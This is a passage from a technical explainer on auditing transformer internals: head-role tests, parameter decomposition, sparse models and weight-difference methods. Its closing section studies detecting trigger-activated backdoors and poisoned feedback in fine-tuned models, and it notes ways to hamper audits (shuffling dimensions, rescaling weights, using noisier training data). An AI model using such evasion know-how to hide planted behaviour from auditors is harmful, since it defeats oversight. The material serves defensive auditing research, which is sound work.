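Makelov and colleagues report that Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that ROME can edit a fact even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. So a successful edit to a layer isn't evidence that the fact was stored there, and locating a fact helps little in choosing where to edit it.

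The toy network suggests why. Ordinary patching changes an MLP's neurons along a direction that must have length one, so in practice it can't reproduce a ROME edit. But Makelov and colleagues found that a similar intervention, whose direction can have any length, often comes close. They scored each intervention by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, with 1 meaning that the model became certain of it. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores, every score fell below 0.001. The interventions needed this part to work, so an edit may create a new route to the answer without changing the route the model used before. Makelov and colleagues also cite work showing that editing one fact often fails to change other facts that follow from it. If a developer claims to have removed knowledge by editing the layer that held it, an auditor should test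 related questions as well as the edited one.

### Four tests of a head's role

Even a head that survives ablation tests may not have the role its label suggests. In his paper from June 2026, Quirke separates four properties that researchers often run together:

1. Necessity means that ablating the head damages the behaviour.
2. Decodability means that a simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's output.
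3. Same-prompt repair means that restoring the head's normal output on the same prompt undoes the damage.
4. Cross-prompt transfer means that moving the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model perform the original one.

He looked for these properties in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using 25 prompts for each of six tasks. Five tasks were computations (arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times), and the sixth, factual recall, served as a comparison. Of the 18 combinations of model and task, 13 had a selective set of heads, two had damage that spread further to other tasks, and three failed the test of selectivity. Classifiers identified the task from the selected heads' outputs between 76% and 93% of the time. Some of the strongest directions in those outputs followed surface features of the prompt, such as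 the answer string, instead of the computation.

In Qwen, ablating five selected heads reduced the probability of the right answer on clock times to about 15% of its original value, while no other task fell below about 62%. Restoring the normal output of the most important of the five, a first-layer head, at the prompt tokens repaired most of the damage. This head therefore passed the first three tests.

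Quirke then took this head's output from a prompt that added hours to a time and put it into a matching prompt that subtracted them. The log-probability of the addition's answer rose by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as likely, as expected if the head carried the instruction to add. But when both prompts asked for the same operation and differed only in surface form, the patch still raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer, by 1.338. Even impossible answers became more likely. The patch was therefore moving general information about the source prompt, and without the same-operation control, the first result would have looked like evidence that the head carries addition.

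In Quirke's main comparison, eight heads or groups of heads repaired most of their own damage at the prompt tokens, but none transferred a computation cleanly. One Llama head for digit properties repaired all of its damage, yet moving its output to another prompt changed the log-probability of the source answer by only 0.001.

Broader controls also weakened the seemingly strong case for calling a group of heads in Qwen "the arithmetic heads". The leading head in the group acts almost entirely while the model produces its answer. But on a larger set of prompts, removing the group cut exact accuracy on arithmetic by 9.2 percentage points and accuracy on another task by 10, so the label would be misleading.

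A failed transfer is informative only if the method can detect a successful one. Quirke tested the method on a function vector, an internal state known to encode a task. Adding this vector to Qwen's residual stream raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. He also trained a tiny transformer three times to add and subtract. In one run, a compact state for the operation formed, and his intervention overrode the prompt 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two runs were inconclusive because no such state had formed.

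These checks only partly support the method, because neither involved overriding an explicit instruction through a head in a full-sized model. The full transfer test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, and most of the figures for heads have no confidence intervals. Quirke says he has not shown that portable states are absent, and they might exist in MLPs, in groups of components or in heads he didn't test. But his results show that the first three properties don't imply the fourth.

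### A minimum set of tests

How much testing is needed depends on the claim. An auditor needs the transfer test to claim that a head "does addition", but not to claim only that the model depends on the head.

| Claim about a head | Minimum tests |
|---|---|
| The model needs it for this behaviour | Ablate it on fresh prompts, using average or resampled outputs. Compare the effect with that of random heads and with the effect on unrelated tasks. Report the change in margin and the share of changed answers, with confidence intervals. |
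| It plays no part in this behaviour | Check its direct contribution, patch it in both directions, and test it again after ablating the heads already known to matter. |
| It belongs to a complete circuit | Remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model, including sets chosen to make the two differ. Check that the head matters after some set of other heads has gone. |
| One direction of its output carries certain information | Patch the whole head as well, and repeat the search for a direction with the head's weights randomised. |
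| It carries a particular operation | Move its output into prompts that ask for another operation. Include controls with the same answer, the same operation and a random change of equal size, and show that the method can detect a known case. |

By this standard, GPT-2 small does not need the Name Mover Heads to answer "Mary", since ablating all three reduces the margin by only 5%. The evidence supports the narrower claim that these heads supply much of the signal for the right name on this family of sentences when the model is intact.

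## Splitting weights into parts that cross head boundaries

Auditors who read, ablate or patch one head at a time assume that the head is a sensible unit to study. The architecture partly supports this, because each head has its own softmax and therefore one attention pattern for a given text, which the other heads in its layer can't change. But one pattern can serve several purposes, and a purpose can be spread over several heads. Elhelo and Geva found both cases among the heads they labelled. If functions and heads don't match one to one, a list of labelled heads may describe the model poorly even when every label is correct.

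### Two functions in two heads

Imagine a layer with two heads, each with one value dimension instead of 64. Both heads attend fully to the same earlier noun, where the residual stream records two properties, "female" and "plural". The layer's value matrix has a row for each property and a column for each head. Its output matrix has a row for each head and a column for each property:

$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 2&1\\1&2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 2&-1\\-1&2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W_V W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 3&0\\0&3 \end{pmatrix}$$

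The layer as a whole copies each property with strength 3 and doesn't mix them. The OV matrices of the separate heads look quite different:

$$W_{OV}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 4&-2\\2&-1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W_{OV}^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} -1&2\\-2&4 \end{pmatrix}$$

When the noun is female and singular, head 1 adds 4 to "female" and subtracts 2 from "plural". Head 2 subtracts 1 from "female" and adds 2 to "plural", so together they add 3 to "female" and leave "plural" unchanged. An auditor who read only head 1 would wrongly conclude that female nouns push the layer's output toward the singular. Ablating head 1 would be just as misleading, because the same noun would then give −1 for "female" and 2 for "plural".

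The value matrix can also be split by rows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2&1\\1&2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2&1\\0&0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0&0\\1&2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices on the right have rank one and cross the boundary between the heads. Deleting the first stops the layer from copying "female" but doesn't change how it copies "plural". These parts are therefore better units for auditing this layer than the heads are.

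Researchers sometimes call this attention head superposition. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use the term only for a layer that performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over. The toy layer doesn't meet this definition because it has only two functions in two heads. A third function would have to overlap with the others, and the interference would be tolerable only if the model rarely used them at the same time.

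Finding the right parts is hard because there are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts. Singular value decomposition can split a single head into perpendicular directions, but it gives the wrong parts here. It splits $W_V$ into one part that reads "female plus plural" and another that reads "female minus plural". Separate parts for "female" and "plural" are better because many nouns have one property without the other, so the model often needs only one of the two parts. The matrix alone doesn't contain this information about nouns.

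### From APD to VPD

Parameter decomposition uses this idea to split a model's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, with as few parts as possible needed on any one input. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. It used gradients to estimate which parts mattered on each input. But every part had a number for every weight in the model, so a thousand parts took a thousand times the model's memory.

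Later that year, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues published stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one parts called subcomponents. A rank-one part of a 768-by-768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers to store instead of 589,824. SPD also replaced the gradient estimates with a trained network that predicts which subcomponents matter for an input, and checked the predictions by ablating random combinations of the others. Researchers tried both versions mainly on toy models, although one group applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2 small.

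The interpretability company Goodfire and its collaborators published the third version, adversarial parameter decomposition, in May 2026. They abbreviate it to VPD because APD was taken. It works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of subcomponents plus a remainder $\Delta$. Subcomponent $c$ reads a direction $r_c$ and writes a direction $w_c$:

$$W = \sum_c r_c^{\top} w_c + \Delta$$

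2. Run the model on some text and pass its activations to a second network, the causal importance function. For each subcomponent at each token, this network returns a score $g_c$ between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay, and 0 means that removing any fraction of it should make no difference.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a mask $m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,s_c$, where $s_c$ is any number from 0 to 1. If $g_c$ is 1, the mask is always 1. If $g_c$ is 0, the mask can take any value. The remainder always has a score of 0.
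4. Run the model with the masked weights $W'_s$ and compare its output probabilities with the original ones. Adjust the subcomponents and the importance function to reduce the difference while keeping the scores low.

There may be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets the method represent functions in superposition. The numbers $s_c$ come from two sources. Some are random, and an optimiser chooses the others by gradient ascent to change the output as much as possible. The full loss has five terms:

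$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rand}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

In the table, $f$ is the model's output on text $x$, and $D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The importance and frequency terms are averages over tokens, and $n_c$ is the sum of $g_c^{\,p}$ over every token in the batch.

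| Term | Formula | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ | $\max_s D\big(f(x; W),\, f(x; W'_s)\big)$ | Changes in output under the worst masks the optimiser finds |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rand}}$ | $D\big(f(x; W),\, f(x; W'_s)\big)$ for random $s$ | Changes in output under typical masks |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}$ | $\sum_c g_c^{\,p}$ | Needing many subcomponents at one token |
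| $\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}}$ | $\sum_c g_c^{\,p} \log_2(1+n_c)$ | Subcomponents that many tokens need |
| $\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$ | Mean squared entry of $\Delta$ | Leaving weights in the remainder |

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. This raises the penalty on a score of 0.01 from 0.0001 to about 0.16, which strongly pushes the importance function to make small scores exactly zero.

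A rank-one part can combine two unrelated functions, and the frequency term discourages this. Suppose 1,000 tokens in a batch need such a part, half of them for each function. Splitting the part in two leaves the importance term unchanged, because there are still 1,000 scores of 1, but it lowers the frequency term from 1,000 × log₂(1,001), about 9,970, to 2 × 500 × log₂(501), about 8,970.

VPD decomposes weights, but it isn't a weight-only method, because its importance function and loss both require running the model. In Bushnaq and colleagues' experiment, the decomposition processed about 13 billion tokens. The results therefore depend on the text used. If a trigger phrase never occurs in that text, nothing in the training favours a separate subcomponent for the triggered behaviour.

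### Parts that can be removed only together

VPD requires the model to still work when any combination of the unneeded subcomponents is removed, fully or partly, and not only when all of them are removed. Suppose subcomponent A adds 2 to a token's logit and subcomponent B subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 2.

| A | B | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
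| Kept | Kept | 0 |
| Removed | Removed | 0 |
| Removed | Kept | −2 |
| Kept | Removed | +2 |

A test that only removes A and B together would find them unnecessary. Under VPD, if both had scores of 0, the masks $m_A$ and $m_B$ could take any allowed values, and the error would be $2(m_A - m_B)$. Random masks would give an average absolute error of about 0.67, and the optimiser would find the worst case, 2. Raising only A's score to 1 doesn't help, because the masks can still remove B. The error is guaranteed to be zero only when both scores are 1, so both subcomponents must count as necessary.

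This strictness lets an auditor combine explanations of different texts. Suppose A and B counted as unnecessary on one text under the lenient test, while the model needed A but not B on another. Keeping every subcomponent needed on either text would mean keeping A and dropping B, which gives the wrong output on the first text. Bushnaq and colleagues want to be able to combine explanations of single predictions into an explanation of the whole model.

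The strict rule also prevents the method from memorising its training data. Otherwise it could create a separate part for every text, mark that part as necessary only for that text, and reproduce each output perfectly without reflecting how the model works. This would fail under VPD because its masks would switch on many of the parts meant for other texts, which would spoil the output.

If subcomponents A and B back each other up, so that either is enough to produce the output, only removing both does harm. A score of 1 for A and 0 for B then satisfies every test with the lowest penalty. A score of 0 therefore doesn't prove that a subcomponent plays no part in a behaviour, since it may be a backup for one that scored 1.

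The optimiser can also be too strict. Suppose 10,000 unused subcomponents each change the output by 0.01, half of them raising it and half lowering it. Their effects cancel, but an optimiser that kept only the positive ones would raise the output by 50. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to count such subcomponents as necessary, so in their evaluations they make the optimiser use the same $s_c$ for every token in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit accidents in individual texts. They haven't settled how much adversarial robustness a good decomposition should have.

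### How well the parts reproduce a small model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million weights, but not its embeddings. The method allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents but used about 10,000. An average token needed 205 of those 10,000, or about 2%.

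The next table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the subcomponents without the remainder. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the actual next token, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
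| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents that VPD marks as necessary therefore match a model of the same size early in training, so an auditor who studies only them will miss some of what the finished model can do. But loss changes slowly late in training, so the gap looks wider in percentages than in losses.

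The adversarial results are less encouraging, because masking only supposedly unneeded subcomponents can badly damage the model's output if the combination is chosen to do so. After 20 steps of optimising the masks, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320, compared with about 67 when every weight matrix is set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is not as robust as they would like.

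They also compared VPD with transcoders, which are wider networks trained to imitate a model's MLPs using a few active features at a time. When they replaced all four MLPs at once, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts, under all three ways they counted parts. But this comparison favours VPD, because VPD is trained to reproduce the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to reproduce the activations at each layer.

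When the transcoders were also trained using the final output, the best of them did better than VPD under their training conditions. Some of these transcoders were trained on the original model's activations, without the errors that replacing earlier MLPs introduces. They raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested without those errors, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when tested with them. VPD raised it by about 0.32 to 0.42 in every test. This stability may matter more to an auditor than the best score, since it suggests that VPD's parts aren't just compensating for errors elsewhere in the replacement.

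Transcoders also tend to split one feature into several when they have more capacity. VPD had between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents active at least once in a million tokens, whether its capacity was half or four times that of the main experiment.

VPD can find different parts on different runs, even when the number of parts is stable. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, far above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents but well below 1. Two auditors could therefore produce different lists of parts for the same model. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case both lists could be correct.

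### Attention computations across heads

The small model stores the query weights of a layer's six heads in one matrix, and VPD splits this matrix without regard to the boundaries between heads. The write direction of a query subcomponent has six blocks, $w_c^{h}$, one for each head $h$, and the same is true of a key subcomponent $c'$. Apart from the remainders, the QK matrix of head $h$ for two tokens at distance $\tau$ is

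$$W_{QK}^{h,\tau} = \sum_{c,\,c'} r_c^{\top} \left( w_c^{h}\, R_\tau\, (w_{c'}^{h})^{\top} \right) r_{c'}$$

where $R_\tau$ is the rotation that encodes distance. The bracket is a single number. It gives the effect of one pair of subcomponents on the attention score in one head at one distance, when the current token contains $r_c$ and the earlier token contains $r_{c'}$. The model's second layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, so 720 pairs account for nearly everything that determines where its six heads attend. The formula also handles the rotation that makes a plain QK table unreliable in many newer models, because each pair has its own curve over distance. Bushnaq and colleagues do use activations to decide which sign each subcomponent usually has.

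Most of the query and key subcomponents in this layer have some weight in every head. This is only weak evidence that computations cross heads, since no term in the loss favours subcomponents confined to a single head. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore studied three behaviours in detail.

Several heads in the layer attend to the previous token. An auditor who tested heads separately would label head 1 (counting from zero) the previous-token head, because it puts about 60% of its attention there. But one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each necessary on more than 96% of tokens, interact strongly at short distances in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that normally attended there. Ablating any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on the average attention pattern.

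The heads involved don't seem to be copies of one another. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared which directions the heads' OV matrices read, most pairs were about as similar as random matrices, or slightly less similar. One explanation is that several heads together can carry more information from the previous token than one head could, though Bushnaq and colleagues describe these effects as very weak.

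The same query subcomponent also contributes to a second behaviour, with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words such as "the" and "and". Together they direct attention to places where a phrase or line ends. Head 4 attends to such places many tokens back, heads 0 and 5 attend to closer ones, and head 1 attends more to a boundary token when it is the current token. Head 1 therefore contributes to both behaviours, and each involves several heads, much as in the toy layer.

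The third behaviour is more localised. A query subcomponent that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" interacts with one key subcomponent for "it" and another for "there", "here" and "it", most strongly in head 3 and less so in head 5. These interactions help the model recognise phrases such as "there is" and "it seems", but only crudely, since a verb late in a text may attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The query subcomponent also responds strongly to "is" in "she is", but it usually isn't needed there because no matching key is present. An auditor who looked only at how strongly it responds would overestimate how often the model uses it.

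These case studies are a good reason not to treat the head as the only unit, but they come from one layer of one small model, and the third shows that some computations stay mostly within one head. An auditor with a list of important heads could use VPD to check whether ablating one of them removes a whole function, part of one, or parts of several.

### Small circuits that fail under adversarial ablation

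Bushnaq and colleagues also used the subcomponents to trace individual predictions. After "The princess lost", their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction and found a set of six. Four carry information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost", and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six active, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

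The explanation is incomplete. When the optimiser was free to restore any combination of the omitted subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Using the optimiser from the start of the search gave a set of 150 subcomponents, for which the lowest probability found was 0.443. The small circuit predicts "her" better than the full model does because it omits computations that favour other words, which something in the full model must counteract.

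Another example shows that the adversarial test can detect subcomponents that matter in the original model when a simpler test misses them. After "<u,v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the second layer's attention-output subcomponents at "v" from the set they had found. When they used only the importance scores as masks, the remaining set still gave ">" a probability of about 1, but under adversarial masks the probability was 0.021. Removing the same subcomponents from the original model reduced the probability from 0.547 to 0.015, which agrees with the adversarial test.

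Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects much of the earlier work on circuits, including methods that learn a mask over heads and connections. They tested this on their own subcomponents, not on published circuits such as the 26-head circuit for the Mary and John sentences, so we don't know how much those circuits omit.

### Editing emoticons by hand

If a subcomponent has one function, changing it should alter that function and little else. Six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP respond specifically to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the write direction of one of them with a multiple of the unembedding direction for "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o". Replacing colons throughout the text could not have done this, because most colons are not part of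 emoticons.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a low-rank matrix to the weights. Both methods can make "o" more likely, so they compared side effects. LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby tokens less than the manual edit did, but it disturbed general text more. LoRA trained on 947 examples did better on both measures. The manual edit therefore has an advantage mainly when labelled examples are scarce or when someone needs to understand the change. They concede that they chose emoticons because the model had subcomponents devoted to them.

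Goodfire's *Paper Summary* presents such precise edits as a demonstration that VPD finds real computational machinery. This is partly justified, because the edit would have affected much more text if the read direction weren't specific to emoticons. But the experiment replaced the write direction, so it doesn't test any explanation of what the subcomponent normally contributes. ROME had similar success editing facts in layers that didn't seem to store them.

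### Limits and scale

Some subcomponents still combine unrelated functions. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some do two different things, depending on whether the input along the read direction is positive or negative. One of the six subcomponents in the princess circuit responds to female names and text about women, but also to other contexts, perhaps scientific ones. The frequency penalty reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, and there is no accepted measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

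Bushnaq and colleagues used gradients to connect subcomponents, estimating how strongly one influences another on a particular text. The resulting graph shows which parts interact, but it isn't the model's algorithm. Nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone, because it omits what the nonlinear functions do to the combined inputs.

VPD is also better at isolating functions that the model uses only some of the time. If the model uses two functions on nearly every token, the data contain few cases where it uses one without the other. VPD might therefore help less in auditing for a disposition that affects almost everything a model writes than in auditing for a specialised skill.

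The largest gap is in scale. Llama-3.1 70B has about a thousand times as many parameters as the model in this experiment, and many deployed models are larger still. The published dimensions of the causal importance function imply that it has roughly 540 million weights, about 19 times as many as there are in the matrices it helps to decompose. This ratio may well be lower for larger models, but nobody has shown that it is. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the method to need further improvement as it scales. They also suggest decomposing a model on a narrow set of texts, which would take less compute but find only the parts relevant to those texts.

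### Training models with mostly zero weights

A developer could avoid much of this work by training a model whose parts are easier to separate. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers while forcing most of their weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has few connections, so an auditor can follow a computation from one neuron to the next.

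They tested the models on simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. One model solved this with a very small circuit. An early MLP has one neuron that detects quotation marks and another that distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron as a key to find the opening mark and the second as a value to copy its type. Averaged over the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

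At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. A larger model can recover some of the loss, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. They had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The method has to be part of training, so it can't directly explain an existing model, although Gao and colleagues report early results from linking a sparse model to an ordinary one.

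To find these circuits, Gao and colleagues fixed everything outside them at its average value. They also checked that deleting a circuit stops the model from doing the task. Neither step tests for harmful combinations of the omitted parts, so Bushnaq and colleagues' objection to small circuits also applies here. The objection may matter less in a sparse model, where the omitted parts have fewer ways to interact.

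### The dispute over legible neurons

Both approaches assume that the units of an ordinary model are hard to interpret directly. Nick Cammarata's preliminary audit of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B reopened this question in October 2026. Neel Nanda objected to the audit, and he has argued more generally that a partial understanding of a model gives no guarantee about its behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves acknowledge work in which the research lab Transluce argues that neurons describe a model more compactly than researchers had thought. This dispute is about neurons, and its outcome may not apply to heads. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status. The value dimensions inside a head lack this status because $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect the output only through their product. Even if every neuron in Qwen3-32B had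 a clear meaning, an auditor would still have to find out how its attention layers divide computation among the heads.

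## Comparing the weights of two model versions

An auditor can identify which parts of a model changed without first understanding all of them. If a developer fine-tunes a model that others have already examined, the new weights minus the old ones contain everything the training altered. This weight difference consists of one matrix $\Delta W = W' - W$ for each matrix $W$ in the old version and its counterpart $W'$ in the new one. Subtraction takes little compute and no prompts, but choosing what to subtract and interpreting the result are harder.

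### When subtraction makes sense

The two versions must have the same architecture and a common ancestor. The ancestor matters because many different sets of weights define the same function. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with their blocks of the output matrix, doesn't change what the layer computes. The 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small can be ordered in about 479 million ways. Reordering the 768 coordinates of the residual stream throughout the model doesn't change its outputs either.

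Separately trained models need not have their attention heads in the same order, so an auditor who subtracts one model's weights from the other's might subtract a previous-token head from a name-copying head and get a result that describes neither. For this reason, *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights* treats sets of weights that define the same function as a single point when it compares models.

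The size of the difference usually reveals a mismatch. If two unrelated matrices have the same norm, their difference has a norm about 1.41 times that norm, while fine-tuning normally changes a matrix by much less than its own norm. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) points out that someone could defeat a subtraction-based method by shuffling a fine-tuned model's hidden dimensions, but that an auditor could detect the shuffling from the norm of the difference.

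Developers often fine-tune a model in several stages, and a comparison with the original base model shows only the combined changes from all of them. To isolate the changes from one stage, the auditor needs the weights from immediately before it.

### How much a head has changed

An auditor should compare a head's OV and QK products, not its four separate matrices, because doubling $W_V$ and halving $W_O$ changes both matrices and leaves the head's function untouched. Multiplying out the new OV product and subtracting the old one gives

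$$\Delta W_{OV} = (\Delta W_V)\,W_O + W_V\,(\Delta W_O) + (\Delta W_V)(\Delta W_O)$$

Suppose a head has a single value weight of 2 and a single output weight of 3, so their product is 6. The table shows two changes to the head.

| Change | $(\Delta W_V) W_O$ | $W_V (\Delta W_O)$ | $(\Delta W_V)(\Delta W_O)$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights grow by 10% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 1.26 |
| Value weight doubles, output weight halves | 6 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

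When both changes are small, the third term is tiny, so an auditor could ignore it. But in the second row, leaving it out would give a change of 3 in a head that hasn't changed.

Ordinary training is unlikely to rescale a head like this, because rescaling doesn't change the loss. But someone who wanted to make a comparison harder could do it in seconds. Doubling the gains of a layer normalisation and halving every matrix that takes its output as input also leaves the model's output unchanged, so the auditor should fold the gains into those matrices in both versions before comparing them.

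The relative change of a head's OV matrix is

$$r_{OV} = \frac{\lVert \Delta W_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV} \rVert_F}$$

and the QK matrix has a measure of the same form. For a whole layer, one can add up the squared norms over its heads, above and below the line, and take the square root of the ratio. A list of these numbers for every head and layer shows where training changed the model most.

A relative change of 5% could be a slight adjustment to everything the head does or a large adjustment to one thing. The spectrum of the difference, meaning its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, helps to distinguish them. The share of the change that lies in the $k$ largest directions is

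$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

The difference between two OV matrices in GPT-2 small has at most 128 nonzero singular values, because each matrix has at most 64. If the largest accounts for 90% of the total, the training mostly made the head write one new direction in response to one direction of its input.

The singular values of the difference between two versions' weight matrices can show a change that comparing each version's own singular values would miss. For example, the three-token head that copies "red" and "blue" has the same singular values as the head that swaps them. If fine-tuning turned one into the other, the singular values would stay the same, but the difference matrix would be large.

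Some changes to attention parameters have no effect on the model's output, however large they are. For example, changing a head's key bias in GPT-2 adds the same number to every score for a given query, and the softmax cancels it. In models that rotate queries and keys, a change in this bias can matter, because the rotation makes its contribution depend on the distance between the query and key tokens.

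### WeightWatch

Zhong and Raghunathan cite two earlier studies of weight differences. In 2023, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues strengthened or suppressed abilities by adding or subtracting such differences. In 2024, Samyak Jain and colleagues studied safety training and found that activations changed most along the top singular vectors of the difference. Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, uses these vectors to look for behaviours that fine-tuning introduced, including ones the auditor does not already know about.

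It works in four steps:

1. In each layer, subtract the old attention output matrix from the new one, and do the same for the output matrix of the MLP.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to each difference and keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values, which gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction.
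4. Flag any new conversation in which a token falls outside one of these ranges.

Only the first two steps use the weights alone. They give the auditor a list of directions, but the auditor has to run the model to see what those directions respond to.

Zhong and Raghunathan give a reason to expect a planted trigger among the top directions. A gradient step on one input changes a matrix by a rank-one amount, and repeated steps on the same input keep the total change at rank one. A trigger phrase that recurs in hundreds of training examples produces similar inputs each time, so its effects should concentrate in a few directions, while ordinary examples change the weights in many directions. This is only an intuition, because real training mixes inputs and uses more complicated updates.

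For attention, WeightWatch uses $\Delta W_O$ and leaves out changes to the query, key and value matrices. If training changed only $W_V$, the first term of the expansion could be large, but WeightWatch would find no difference in that layer's attention. It also treats the layer as a whole, using an attention output matrix that contains $W_O$ for every head. To connect a direction with particular heads, an auditor could look at the matching input direction, which has one block of numbers for each head.

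### Backdoors and unlearned topics

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. Zhong and Raghunathan tested models that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. They also tested three models from which other researchers had tried to remove knowledge of a topic. For these models, a correct detection meant flagging a question about that topic. They took the ranges for ordinary use from public collections of chatbot conversations. In the table, a false positive is an ordinary conversation that the method flagged.

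| Fine-tuned model | Flagged after the prompt | Flagged by the end of the reply | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, one trigger word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA, three triggers needed together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA, any of three triggers | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA, "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA, "Discussing OpenAI" | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning, one trigger word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
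| Full fine-tuning, two triggers needed together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning, either of two triggers | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback, one trigger | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Harry Potter removed | 86.0% | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Hazardous biology and cybersecurity removed | 34.2% | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Harmful content blocked by "circuit breakers" | 89.2% | 95.4% | 0.90% |

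*Watch the Weights* summarises the backdoor results as 93% to 100%, which omits the third row. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that row's result to the triggers "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations and so widen the normal ranges. But when they trained a similar model with three unusual trigger words, the method still flagged only 69.7% of replies. Common words therefore can't fully explain the low rate, and several alternative triggers may be harder to catch than one.

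Much of the method's accuracy comes from subtracting the old version's weights. Decomposing the fine-tuned weights without this subtraction still gave perfect detection on two of the five models with poisoned feedback. On another, the method flagged 7% of triggered replies and 10% of ordinary conversations, which is no better than chance.

Detection also depends on the data used to train the backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan first trained their fully fine-tuned models on a smaller, inconsistent dataset that made the models incoherent. On those models, WeightWatch flagged 56% of replies when the backdoor needed two triggers together and 73% when either of two triggers was enough. With better data, it flagged 100% and 93%. An attacker who used worse data might be harder to catch, though the backdoor might also work less well.

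A flag doesn't show that a backdoor works, because the weights can begin to respond to a trigger before the model has fully learned the behaviour. In the fully fine-tuned models, the method flagged every prompt with the single trigger word after 100 training steps, but the backdoors took about 250 steps to develop fully.

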